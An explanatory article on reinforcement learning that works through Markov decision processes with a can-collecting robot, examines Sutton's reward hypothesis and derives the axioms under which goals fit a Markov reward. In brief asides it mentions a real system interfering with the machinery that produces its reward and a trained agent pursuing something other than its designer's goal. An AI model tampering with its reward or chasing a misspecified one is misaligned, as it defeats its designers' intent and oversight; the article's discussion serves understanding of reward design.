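# The reward hypothesis and the problem of designing rewards

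## Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a single number, the reward, that arrives after each action. Nobody shows the system the correct action, so it has to discover which actions bring reward. An action often matters more for the situations it leads to than for its immediate reward. The reward hypothesis, stated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of such rewards. Reward design means choosing the rewards so that a system that collects a lot of them also does what somebody wanted. Both subjects rest on the same few definitions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a chapter of the textbook that the computing society ACM calls the field's standard reference, sets them out in the form that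 most of the field uses.

### The loop of state, action and reward

The *agent* is whatever learns and chooses, and the *environment* is everything outside it. They interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the environment's current state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$, and the agent chooses again. The record of the interaction is a sequence:

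$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

States and actions in this scheme can take many forms and have any amount of structure, but a reward is always a single number. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting the voltages in a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. In another of their examples, the agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is a long list of sensor readings and ingredients, the action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces the chemical.

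A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, makes the loop precise. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a set of possible rewards, and a function $p$ that gives the probability of each next state and reward:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\, R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\, A_t=a\}$$

In words: for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, this is the chance that it lands in state $s'$ and collects reward $r$. The formula mentions the present state and action and nothing earlier. That omission is the *Markov property*:

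$$\Pr\{S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t\} = \Pr\{S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, R_1, \dots, S_t, A_t\}$$

A state has the Markov property if, given that state and the current action, the earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. If a robot's battery drains faster with age, a state that lists only the battery's charge lacks the Markov property, but one that also lists its age may have it. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest state and action. A designer who wants to use a Markov reward for every tenth can a robot collects must first add a running count of cans to the state.

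### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto illustrate an MDP with a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It runs on a rechargeable battery, and its state is the charge level, high or low. At either level it can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3.

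The textbook leaves the probabilities and the average numbers of cans as symbols. Suppose that a spell of waiting yields one can on average and a spell of searching yields two, or none if the battery runs flat. Suppose also that a spell of searching drains a high battery to low half the time, and a low battery to flat half the time. The whole environment then fits into seven lines.

| Battery | Action | Next battery level | Probability | Average reward |
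|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

### Policies, returns and values

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Formally it is a function

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t=a \mid S_t=s\},$$

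the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it finds itself in state $s$. With two actions on a high battery and three on a low one, the robot has six policies that involve no randomness. Two of them will do for comparison. Call *bold* the policy of searching whatever the charge, and *cautious* the policy of searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one.

Comparing policies takes a measure of a whole stream of rewards. This is the *return*. Where the interaction has a natural end, as a game or a trip through a maze has, the return can be the plain sum of the rewards up to the end. The robot's working life has no such end, and a plain sum may then grow without limit for good policies and mediocre ones alike. The usual remedy is to discount:

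$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. As $\gamma$ gets closer to 1, the agent becomes more far-sighted, giving more weight to later rewards.

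The choice of return is part of the task, as one of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows. An agent receives +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and the return is the plain sum of these rewards. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the agent gains nothing by escaping sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, an escape on the tenth step gives a return from the start of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, and an earlier escape gives a higher return. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze has much the same effect without discounting.

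The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy from then on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The return from now on equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on. Values therefore obey a similar relation, the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

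The value of a state equals the average, over everything that might happen next, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so the robot example has two, which can be solved with school algebra.

### How one number changes the best policy

Take $\gamma = 0.9$, and write $h$ and $l$ for the values of a high and a low battery. Under the cautious policy the equations are

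$$h = 2 + 0.9\,(0.5h + 0.5l), \qquad l = 0 + 0.9h.$$

Putting $0.9h$ in place of $l$ leaves $0.145h = 2$, so $h$ is about 13.79 and $l$ about 12.41. Under the bold policy the equation for the high battery stays as it was, and the one for the low battery becomes

$$l = 0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot (-3) + 0.9\,(0.5h + 0.5l),$$

which gives $h = 8.75$ and $l = 6.25$. The cautious robot is far ahead from either charge level. The bold robot does worse even than one that waits for ever, which has a value of 10 throughout. None of the other policies beats the cautious one either, and this makes it *optimal*: in every state its value is at least as high as that of any other policy. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy.

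The same figures show the difference between reward and value. In *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, Sutton and Barto say that reward indicates what is good immediately and value what is good in the long run. When the robot's battery is low, the average immediate reward is 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −0.5 for searching, so an agent that considered only immediate reward would wait. If the robot behaves cautiously afterwards, adding the discounted value of what follows gives totals of 12.17 for waiting, 12.41 for recharging and 11.29 for searching. Recharging is then the best choice, even though it earns no immediate reward, because it leads to a state with a value of 13.79. The environment provides rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from long experience, and most of the algorithms in the book are built around methods for doing that efficiently.

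Now change a single entry in the table, the reward for a rescue, and leave the office, the battery and the cans alone.

| Reward for a rescue | Bold, from high / low | Cautious, from high / low | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 8.75 / 6.25 | 13.79 / 12.41 | cautious |
| −1 | 13.25 / 11.75 | 13.79 / 12.41 | cautious |
| 0 | 15.50 / 14.50 | 13.79 / 12.41 | bold |

Raising the rescue reward doesn't change the values of the cautious policy, because the cautious robot never needs rescuing. The values of the bold policy rise with the reward and exceed the cautious values once it passes about −0.76. At a reward of 0, the bold policy is the best of the six policies. Over a long run, the bold robot averages 1.5 cans per step and needs rescuing on one step in four, while the cautious robot averages 1.33 cans per step. Whoever sets the rescue reward is in effect deciding how many extra cans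 justify a rescue.

Some changes to the rewards don't affect how the policies rank. For example, adding 1 to every reward in the robot's table raises every value by 10. This depends on the task never ending. In a maze where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the best policy is then never to leave.

The best policy also depends on the transition probabilities. If searching on a low battery ran it flat one time in ten instead of one time in two, the bold policy would be best even with a reward of −3 for a rescue. Farsang (2020) reports a similar switch in *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, an interactive demonstration of the problem. At the basic settings, recharging is best on a low battery, but when a transition probability is set to 0.9, searching is best at both charge levels.

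### Who supplies the reward

In the formal picture, the reward comes from the environment, even though the program that counts the robot's cans presumably runs on the robot's own computer. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, wherever it is located. The motors, gripper and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the computation of the reward, because it defines the agent's task. An agent free to set its own reward could choose a large number at every step and would have nothing left to learn. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. This boundary is a modelling rule, and it does not stop a real system from interfering with the machinery that produces its reward.

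Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, apply the rule to animals. They divide the learner's environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, which belongs to the animal but not to the learner, because an animal's reward signals arise inside its body, for example in its dopamine system. They also note that the theory of reinforcement learning does not depend on where rewards come from, as long as the rewards are bounded in size. They consider this both a strength, because it makes the theory general, and a weakness, because it puts off the question of what the rewards should be.

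With artificial systems, the source of the reward is usually a person. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) uses the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The code for the reward is part of the simulated environment, so in a sense the environment provides it, but only because somebody decided that an upright pole was good and wrote a function to match. Sutton and Barto describe two functions that person could choose for this task: +1 for every step the pole stays up, or, with discounting, −1 each time it falls and 0 otherwise. Under either, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

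The person or team that chooses the reward function is the *designer*. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call the designer Alice and the agent Bob. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob learns to maximise whatever reward he receives. Before Alice chooses a reward function, Bob's environment is an MDP without one, which the paper calls a controlled Markov process. In the robot's case, this would include the office, the cans and the battery, but no reward for collecting a can or penalty for a flat battery. Alice has to decide what the task is and then, separately, which reward function will convey it to Bob. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), uses a similar set-up and allows the designer and agent to observe different things. For example, the robot registers its charge level, while its designer may also notice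 that a colleague has to leave a meeting to fetch it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two reward functions, $r^*$ for the designer's actual preferences among outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the approximation that the agent maximises. The robot example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the designer considers a rescue as bad as losing three cans, but forgets to include rescues in $\hat{r}$, so they count for 0. An agent that learns well will settle on the bold policy, which is the best under $\hat{r}$, with a value of 15.5 from a high battery. Under $r^*$, the same policy has a value of 8.75, which is less than the 10 the robot would get by standing still and waiting.

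## What the reward hypothesis claims

Comparing $r^*$ with $\hat{r}$ only makes sense if some reward function captures what the designer wants. The reward hypothesis extends that assumption to every goal. Sutton states it as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..."

### Where the wording comes from

Abel and colleagues call the claim "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis". They cite 2004 for a page on Sutton's website and 2017 for Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University and one of their co-authors. Sutton's 2018 textbook has almost the same sentence, with "the maximization" for "maximization" and "called reward" for "reward". A note in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* credits Littman with suggesting the idea in a personal communication.

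Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples rather than a proof. They grant that stating goals as rewards might look limiting, but note that researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion at every step, and that a can-collecting robot might lose reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. In the same chapter, they concede that the framework may fail to represent some learning problems usefully, and in one exercise they ask readers to think of clear exceptions.

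Sutton later suggested that people may be "really complicated reward maximisers interacting with a really complicated world", in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson published in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He admitted that this can sound reductionist and almost demeaning, but compared it with the idea from physics that people are made of atoms, which they have got used to. Others have grown more cautious about the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among three assumptions that have shaped reinforcement learning without enough scrutiny, though they would refine it and discard the other two. When Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, the discussion included the origins of reward, according to Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

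### The claim, phrase by phrase

The phrase "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" covers every goal, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute the hypothesis. But the phrase leaves open what a goal is. In their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) give a formal version, which states that for any task and any environment, there is a reward function that realises the task in that environment. On this version, a designer may write a new reward function for every office the robot works in. Bowling and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They define a goal as a preference relation over histories (records of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. The environment limits which histories can occur but isn't part of the goal, so a reward function that matches the goal has to match it in every office. They also treat the agent's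 own goals separately from a designer's goals.

Because the hypothesis is about expected value, only the average return counts. An agent that maximises it is indifferent between a certain return of 10 and a coin toss between 0 and 20. A designer may well prefer ten cans for certain to an even chance of none or twenty. The reward can reflect this preference if the state includes a running count of cans. Suppose the first ten cans earn 1 each and any further cans earn 0.5 each. Without discounting, the certain option gives a return of 10 and the gamble an average of 7.5. The reward function now makes the agent avoid the gamble, but the agent is still neutral about risks to its return. Littman named risk aversion and diversity of behaviour as challenges to the hypothesis in a guest lecture for an online course, which Bochman (2022) summarises in *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes.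 Diversity is a challenge because some deterministic policy is always optimal in a finite MDP, so maximising expected return gives an agent no reason to vary what it does.

Because rewards form a "cumulative sum", a gain at one moment can offset a loss at another. The wording doesn't specify whether rewards are discounted or when, if ever, the sum stops. Littman's lecture included the common scheme of giving −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal. This scheme can fail to distinguish between policies if the agent can get stuck for ever. Suppose the risk of that is 1% under a careful policy and 2% under a careless one. Without discounting, the expected sum is minus infinity for both. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by comparing totals over the first $n$ steps and preferring a policy whose total is at least as high from some $n$ onwards. In the long run the careful policy loses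 about 0.01 per step and the careless one 0.02, so the careful policy is preferred. They also let the discount depend on the latest observation and action, so a single formula covers plain totals, long-run averages, constant discounting and tasks that end.

The word "received" leaves open who computes the reward. In Bowling and colleagues' scheme, the agent may compute it from its own observations, or an outside observer may supply it. Littman lists more concrete sources: a programmer can write the reward function, people can give feedback, the system can infer a reward from examples of good behaviour, or a process like evolution can select one. Mathewson points out that most researchers presume a meaningful signal is available at every moment in any environment. The word "received" does rule out a reward that depends on the complete history when neither the agent nor the observer can remember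 that much.

A "scalar" is a single number, so everything that matters has to go on one scale. Littman's example was the air conditioning in a car. Its fuel use is easy to measure, but the passengers' comfort is much harder to measure, and one passenger may be cold while another is still too hot. A reward function has to specify how much fuel a given amount of comfort is worth and how to weigh one passenger's comfort against another's. Critics of using a single number doubt that every goal allows such exchange rates.

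Littman also wondered whether maximisation suits human life, since we don't usually admire the single-minded pursuit of one goal. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because a single number can combine many concerns, and an agent that maximises it may behave like a person with many interests. He also suggested that people may need time to find out which goals they should pursue. This doubt is harder to answer, because a reward function has to assign rewards from the start.

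The words "well thought of" make the hypothesis a claim about description. Reward may be a good way to describe a system's goal even if the system contains no reward signal. Sutton takes a similar view of goals in general. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on a 2016 post by Sutton, reports that Sutton asked whether a thermostat has a goal and borrowed his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that whether a system has a goal depends partly on its observer, and that we should think of it as having one when that helps us understand its behaviour. The hypothesis includes no standard for how good a description in terms of reward has to be, and with a low enough standard it is true of everything.

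### A reward that makes any policy optimal

Suppose it is enough that, for any behaviour somebody might want, there is a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. The proof takes a few lines. Let $\pi$ be any policy that picks one definite action, $\pi(s)$, in each state $s$, and set

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects +1, the largest possible reward, at every step. A single departure from $\pi$, $k$ steps from now, lowers the discounted return by $2\gamma^k$. So $\pi$ is optimal from every state, and it is the only optimal policy. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states and actions.

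With $\gamma = 0.9$, whichever policy the designer chooses has a value of 10. A designer could use this method to make the can-collecting robot wait forever when its battery is high and search only when it is low. If the designer doesn't mind other policies being optimal too, an even simpler method is to set all rewards to zero, which makes every policy optimal, as Abel and Herrmann note in their slides.

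On this reading the hypothesis is true but empty. The designer has to know $\pi(s)$ for every state to write the reward function, and anyone who knows that could install the policy directly. An agent can learn from the reward only what the designer has already worked out. No observation could count against the claim, because the same construction works for a robot that drives in circles and for one that collects cans. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour reduces the role of computation to carrying out a policy that the goal has already specified. Sutton and Barto want the designer to use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve and to let the agent work out how.

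Another problem arises whenever an agent learns imperfectly. Suppose the designer's preferences are those of the original robot example, with −3 for a rescue. The designer has worked out that the cautious policy is best and gives the agent +1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for each that doesn't. The table shows the values of three policies when the robot starts with a high battery.

| Policy | Value by the designer's preferences | Value by the +1/−1 rewards |
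|---|---|---|
| cautious | 13.79 | 10 |
| always wait | 10 | −10 |
| bold | 8.75 | 1 |

The cautious policy ranks first in both columns, but the order of the other two differs. The bold robot takes the same action as the cautious one whenever its battery is high, and it earns credit for that under the +1/−1 rewards. The waiting robot never takes the same action as the cautious one and scores −10, although the designer would rather have a robot that waits than one that keeps needing rescue. Of the five other deterministic policies, the bold one ranks highest under the +1/−1 rewards, so an agent that just missed the best policy could easily end up with the bold policy.

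More demanding readings therefore require the reward to do more than identify the best policy. Abel and Herrmann's slides distinguish three ways to state a task. A designer can name a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that reach a goal in fewer than ten steps on average. A designer can also rank policies, for example by preferring those that reach the goal within five steps to those that need up to ten, and caring about no others. Or a designer can rank trajectories, which are possible sequences of events, with safe arrival at the top and anything that touches lava at the bottom. Bowling and colleagues set a strict standard of this kind, requiring the reward to rank one policy at least as high as another exactly when the goal does.

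These readings give the claim content. A designer may know that a rescue is as bad as losing three cans without knowing which policy is best, so the agent still has to find that policy. But these readings also mean that the hypothesis can be false, because it holds only for goals that satisfy certain axioms, and some goals that are easy to put into words do not.

### Claims that resemble it

The reward hypothesis is most closely related to the expected utility hypothesis. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people faced with risk maximise the expectation of utility, which grows more slowly than money. This explained why nobody would pay a fortune to play a particular game of chance even though its average payout is infinite. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of rationality, there is a utility function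 whose expectation ranks the gambles in the same order. The theorem assigns one number to each complete outcome. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), it can also assign a number to each course of events that an agent might live through, but it treats each one as a separate item. The preferences must meet a further condition for that number to be a sum of rewards, one for each step.

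Expected utility can represent some preferences that a sum of separate rewards cannot. For example, a traveller on a two-leg trip chooses the scenic road or the motorway for each leg, and prefers the second road to match the first. Expected utility can represent this preference because each of the four possible trips gets its own number. A sum of one reward per leg cannot, because the reward for a scenic second leg would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for a motorway one. To use a sum, the designer must add the choice of first leg to the state.

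*Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, because those abilities are useful for getting reward. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, decide where to store them and remember where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs a comparable range of skills. Under this hypothesis, each ability does not need its own objective, such as object recognition for perception, parsing and sentiment analysis for language, or equilibrium play for social intelligence.

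Neither hypothesis implies the other. A reward function might exist for every goal even if agents that learn from reward never acquire language, and reward might be enough to produce intelligence even if a few human goals fit no reward function. An objection to one may therefore not apply to the other. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain perception, language, imitation and much else, and traces the idea to the economists' view of people as seekers of gain and to radical behaviourism, the psychology of stimulus and response. Hanson raised a similar difficulty with Sutton about how children learn to talk. When a mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", the child carries on as before, so it's hard to identify the reward. Hanson also thought that *Reward is enough* should explain how an agent builds a model of its world.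 Sutton replied that this belongs to the methods: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." That reply narrows the claim considerably and leaves open how hard the solution might be.

The reward hypothesis could be true even if biologists found that brains don't maximise reward, because a person's goals might fit a reward function that nothing in the brain computes. *We need a field of reward function design*, a LessWrong essay, summarises two objections by the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh to describing the brain in terms of reinforcement learning, though it warns that he may not endorse the summary. The first is that these terms suggest reward is in the environment, whereas a brain would have to construct it from internal signals. The second is that they suggest the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum. Neither objection counts against the hypothesis,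 because an agent can compute a "received" signal from its own observations, and Sutton's statement of the hypothesis doesn't include a discount factor.

Sutton has still applied the hypothesis to people. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 discussion between Sutton and Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. They distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, giving the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training for a later achievement. They also extended the idea to morality, suggesting that people take their litter home partly for the approval of others. Explanations like this need independent evidence of what the reward is. If approval counts as the reward whenever people tidy up, and convenience whenever they don't, the explanation fits any behaviour, just as the +1/−1 construction does.

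People also confuse the hypothesis with the claim that systems trained on reward come to have reward as their goal. Sutton and Barto write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", which fairly describes the algorithms' purpose. But even if a reward function expresses a goal perfectly, the system trained on it may pursue something else, and only evidence about trained systems can show whether that happens.

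### From goals to intelligence

Much of the interest in the hypothesis comes from combining it with a definition by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. In 1998 McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If achieving a goal always amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, then intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximise that reward, and reinforcement learning is the study of how to do so. Bowling and colleagues conclude that succeeding at reinforcement learning would be sufficient for succeeding at AI. They add that it might even be necessary, since a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly.

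Sutton largely accepts the argument. He told Hanson that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that the ability comes in degrees, with cats rather high on the scale. As early as 1992, he said that part of the appeal of reinforcement learning was that it is "the whole AI problem in a microcosm", a line that Abel and Herrmann quote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "basic AI". *RL vs. LLMs in Sutton's view*, a set of notes on that interview, explains how he contrasts reinforcement learning with large language models. A reinforcement learner acts, observes what happens and improves towards a goal that the reward defines, whereas a large language model learns mainly to predict what people would write and so has no such goal. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, so the contrast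 fits the first stage of training better than the whole process.

Whether the argument works depends on which reading of the hypothesis it uses. On the trivial reading, the reward function already contains the behaviour, which leaves hardly any computation to count as intelligence under McCarthy's definition. The argument needs a stronger reading, in which the goal comes first and the agent has to discover the behaviour, and such a reading holds only under certain conditions. "Succeeding at reinforcement learning" also involves much more than specifying a reward. Backgammon has a simple reward and about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that the fastest computers would need thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation exactly. Programs play it very well by approximation, but people could not work out how to write those programs from the reward alone.

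Littman introduced his lecture by extending the proverb about fish. Giving a man a fish is like traditional programming, and teaching him to fish is like supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct examples. In reinforcement learning, you give him a need for fish and he works out the rest. Littman then said that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to decide which rewards agents should optimise and design algorithms that maximise them. The argument from McCarthy's definition covers only the second task, so even a perfect learner would settle on the bold policy if the designer forgot to penalise rescues.

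## The conditions under which a goal can be written as reward

On the strictest reading of the hypothesis, a reward function must rank any two policies exactly as the goal does. Bowling and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can do this if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of gambles, and they are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth, the reward can be computed from the latest step alone.

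### Goals as preferences between lotteries

At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and this pair is a *transition*, $t$. A *history*, $h$, is a finite sequence of transitions, and $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each of several histories. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ is the lottery that draws from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $B$ otherwise. A goal is a preference relation on lotteries, where $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ that it is better, and $A \sim B$ that the two are equally good.

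An agent chooses a policy, but the history that results usually depends partly on chance. In a given environment, each policy therefore produces a lottery over one-step histories, another over two-step histories, and so on. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good from some number of steps onwards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that the order of the two policies may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. They consider the rule natural, but only one of several ways to get from preferences between outcomes to preferences between policies.

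### Four axioms and a utility function

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the four older axioms with a choice between an apple, a banana and chocolate. Suppose somebody likes apples best, bananas next and chocolate least.

*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. A person offered an apple or a banana prefers one of them or is equally happy with either. The axiom rules out the possibility that the two can't be compared.

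*Transitivity* means that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Someone who preferred apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples would pay a penny to swap an apple for chocolate, another to swap the chocolate for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple.

*Independence* means that for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

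Two coins have the same bias. Heads wins an apple on the first and a banana on the second, and tails wins chocolate on both. Under the axiom, somebody who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the bias. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, the choice of coin makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana.

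*Continuity* means that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. In the example, the person would be indifferent between taking the banana and tossing a coin, with the right bias, for an apple or chocolate.

These are the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries in the same order, so that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $u(A) \ge u(B)$, and gives each lottery the average utility of its outcomes:

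$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

The proof constructs the function by first giving the best snack, the apple, a utility of 1 and the worst, chocolate, a utility of 0. If the break-even point for the banana is a 60% chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.6. These numbers determine every other choice. An even chance of an apple or chocolate has a utility of 0.5, so the person must prefer the banana. An even chance of a banana or chocolate has a utility of 0.3, so the person must prefer it to a 25% chance of an apple. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

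The continuity axiom makes a single number sufficient. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by the mathematician Melvin Hausner. Without continuity, the other three axioms still guarantee a utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared the way a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal.

### A reward with a complete memory

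When the outcomes are histories, the theorem assigns a utility $u(h)$ to each history as a whole. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already provides a reward. Let the reward for a transition be the change in utility that it brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. When the rewards along a history are added up, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. Maximising expected total reward is then the same as maximising expected utility. So if rewards may depend on the whole history, every goal that satisfies the first four axioms fits the hypothesis.

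Suppose the office robot has a vacuum cleaner, and its designer wants it to vacuum the meeting room exactly once. Write $v$ for a step in which it vacuums and $w$ for a step in which it waits. Let a history have a utility of 1 if it contains exactly one $v$ and 0 otherwise. The designer ranks lotteries by the probability of exactly one vacuuming, so the preferences satisfy all four axioms. The formula gives a reward of +1 for the first vacuuming, −1 for the second and 0 for any after that. The action is the same each time, and the reward differs only because of what came before.

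In this example, remembering a small count is enough. In general, the reward may depend on any detail of the past, so whoever computes it needs a complete record. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four possible transitions at each step, which gives about 1.1 trillion different histories of twenty steps. A Markov reward can be computed without this record, but a goal must meet a further condition to be written as one.

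### Deriving the fifth axiom

The condition concerns how much better one thing is than another. A preference relation contains only rankings, but with the help of lotteries it can also express ratios between differences. Suppose that the gap between $A$ and $B$ is $\alpha$ times the gap between $C$ and $D$:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,[u(C) - u(D)].$$

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives $u(A) + \alpha u(D) = u(B) + \alpha u(C)$. Dividing by $1+\alpha$ turns the coefficients on each side into probabilities that add up to 1, so each side is now the utility of a lottery. The statement about gaps has become a statement of indifference:

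$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

Now let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of every history. If the reward for $t$ depends on $t$ alone, then putting $t$ first should add the same amount to $A$ and to $B$. The only other thing it can do is to discount whatever follows. So the gap between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ should be the gap between $A$ and $B$ multiplied by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which may vary from one transition to another but not with what follows. Written as an indifference, this is the axiom that Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. For all lotteries $A$ and $B$ and every transition $t$,

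$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)},$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether you see a good film or a dull one, and one of the two has a queue. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ for queuing, you don't care which film has the queue, because you are equally likely to queue either way and delaying the good film is no worse than delaying the dull one. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, the axiom reduces to $t \cdot A \sim t \cdot B$, so nothing that happens after $t$ matters, as with the final move of a game.

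The reward follows in a few lines. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so set $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Put a history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$. The two sides of the axiom must have equal utility, and after multiplying by $\gamma(t)+1$ this becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

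The utility of a history is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3),$$

which is a return with a discount that can change from step to step.

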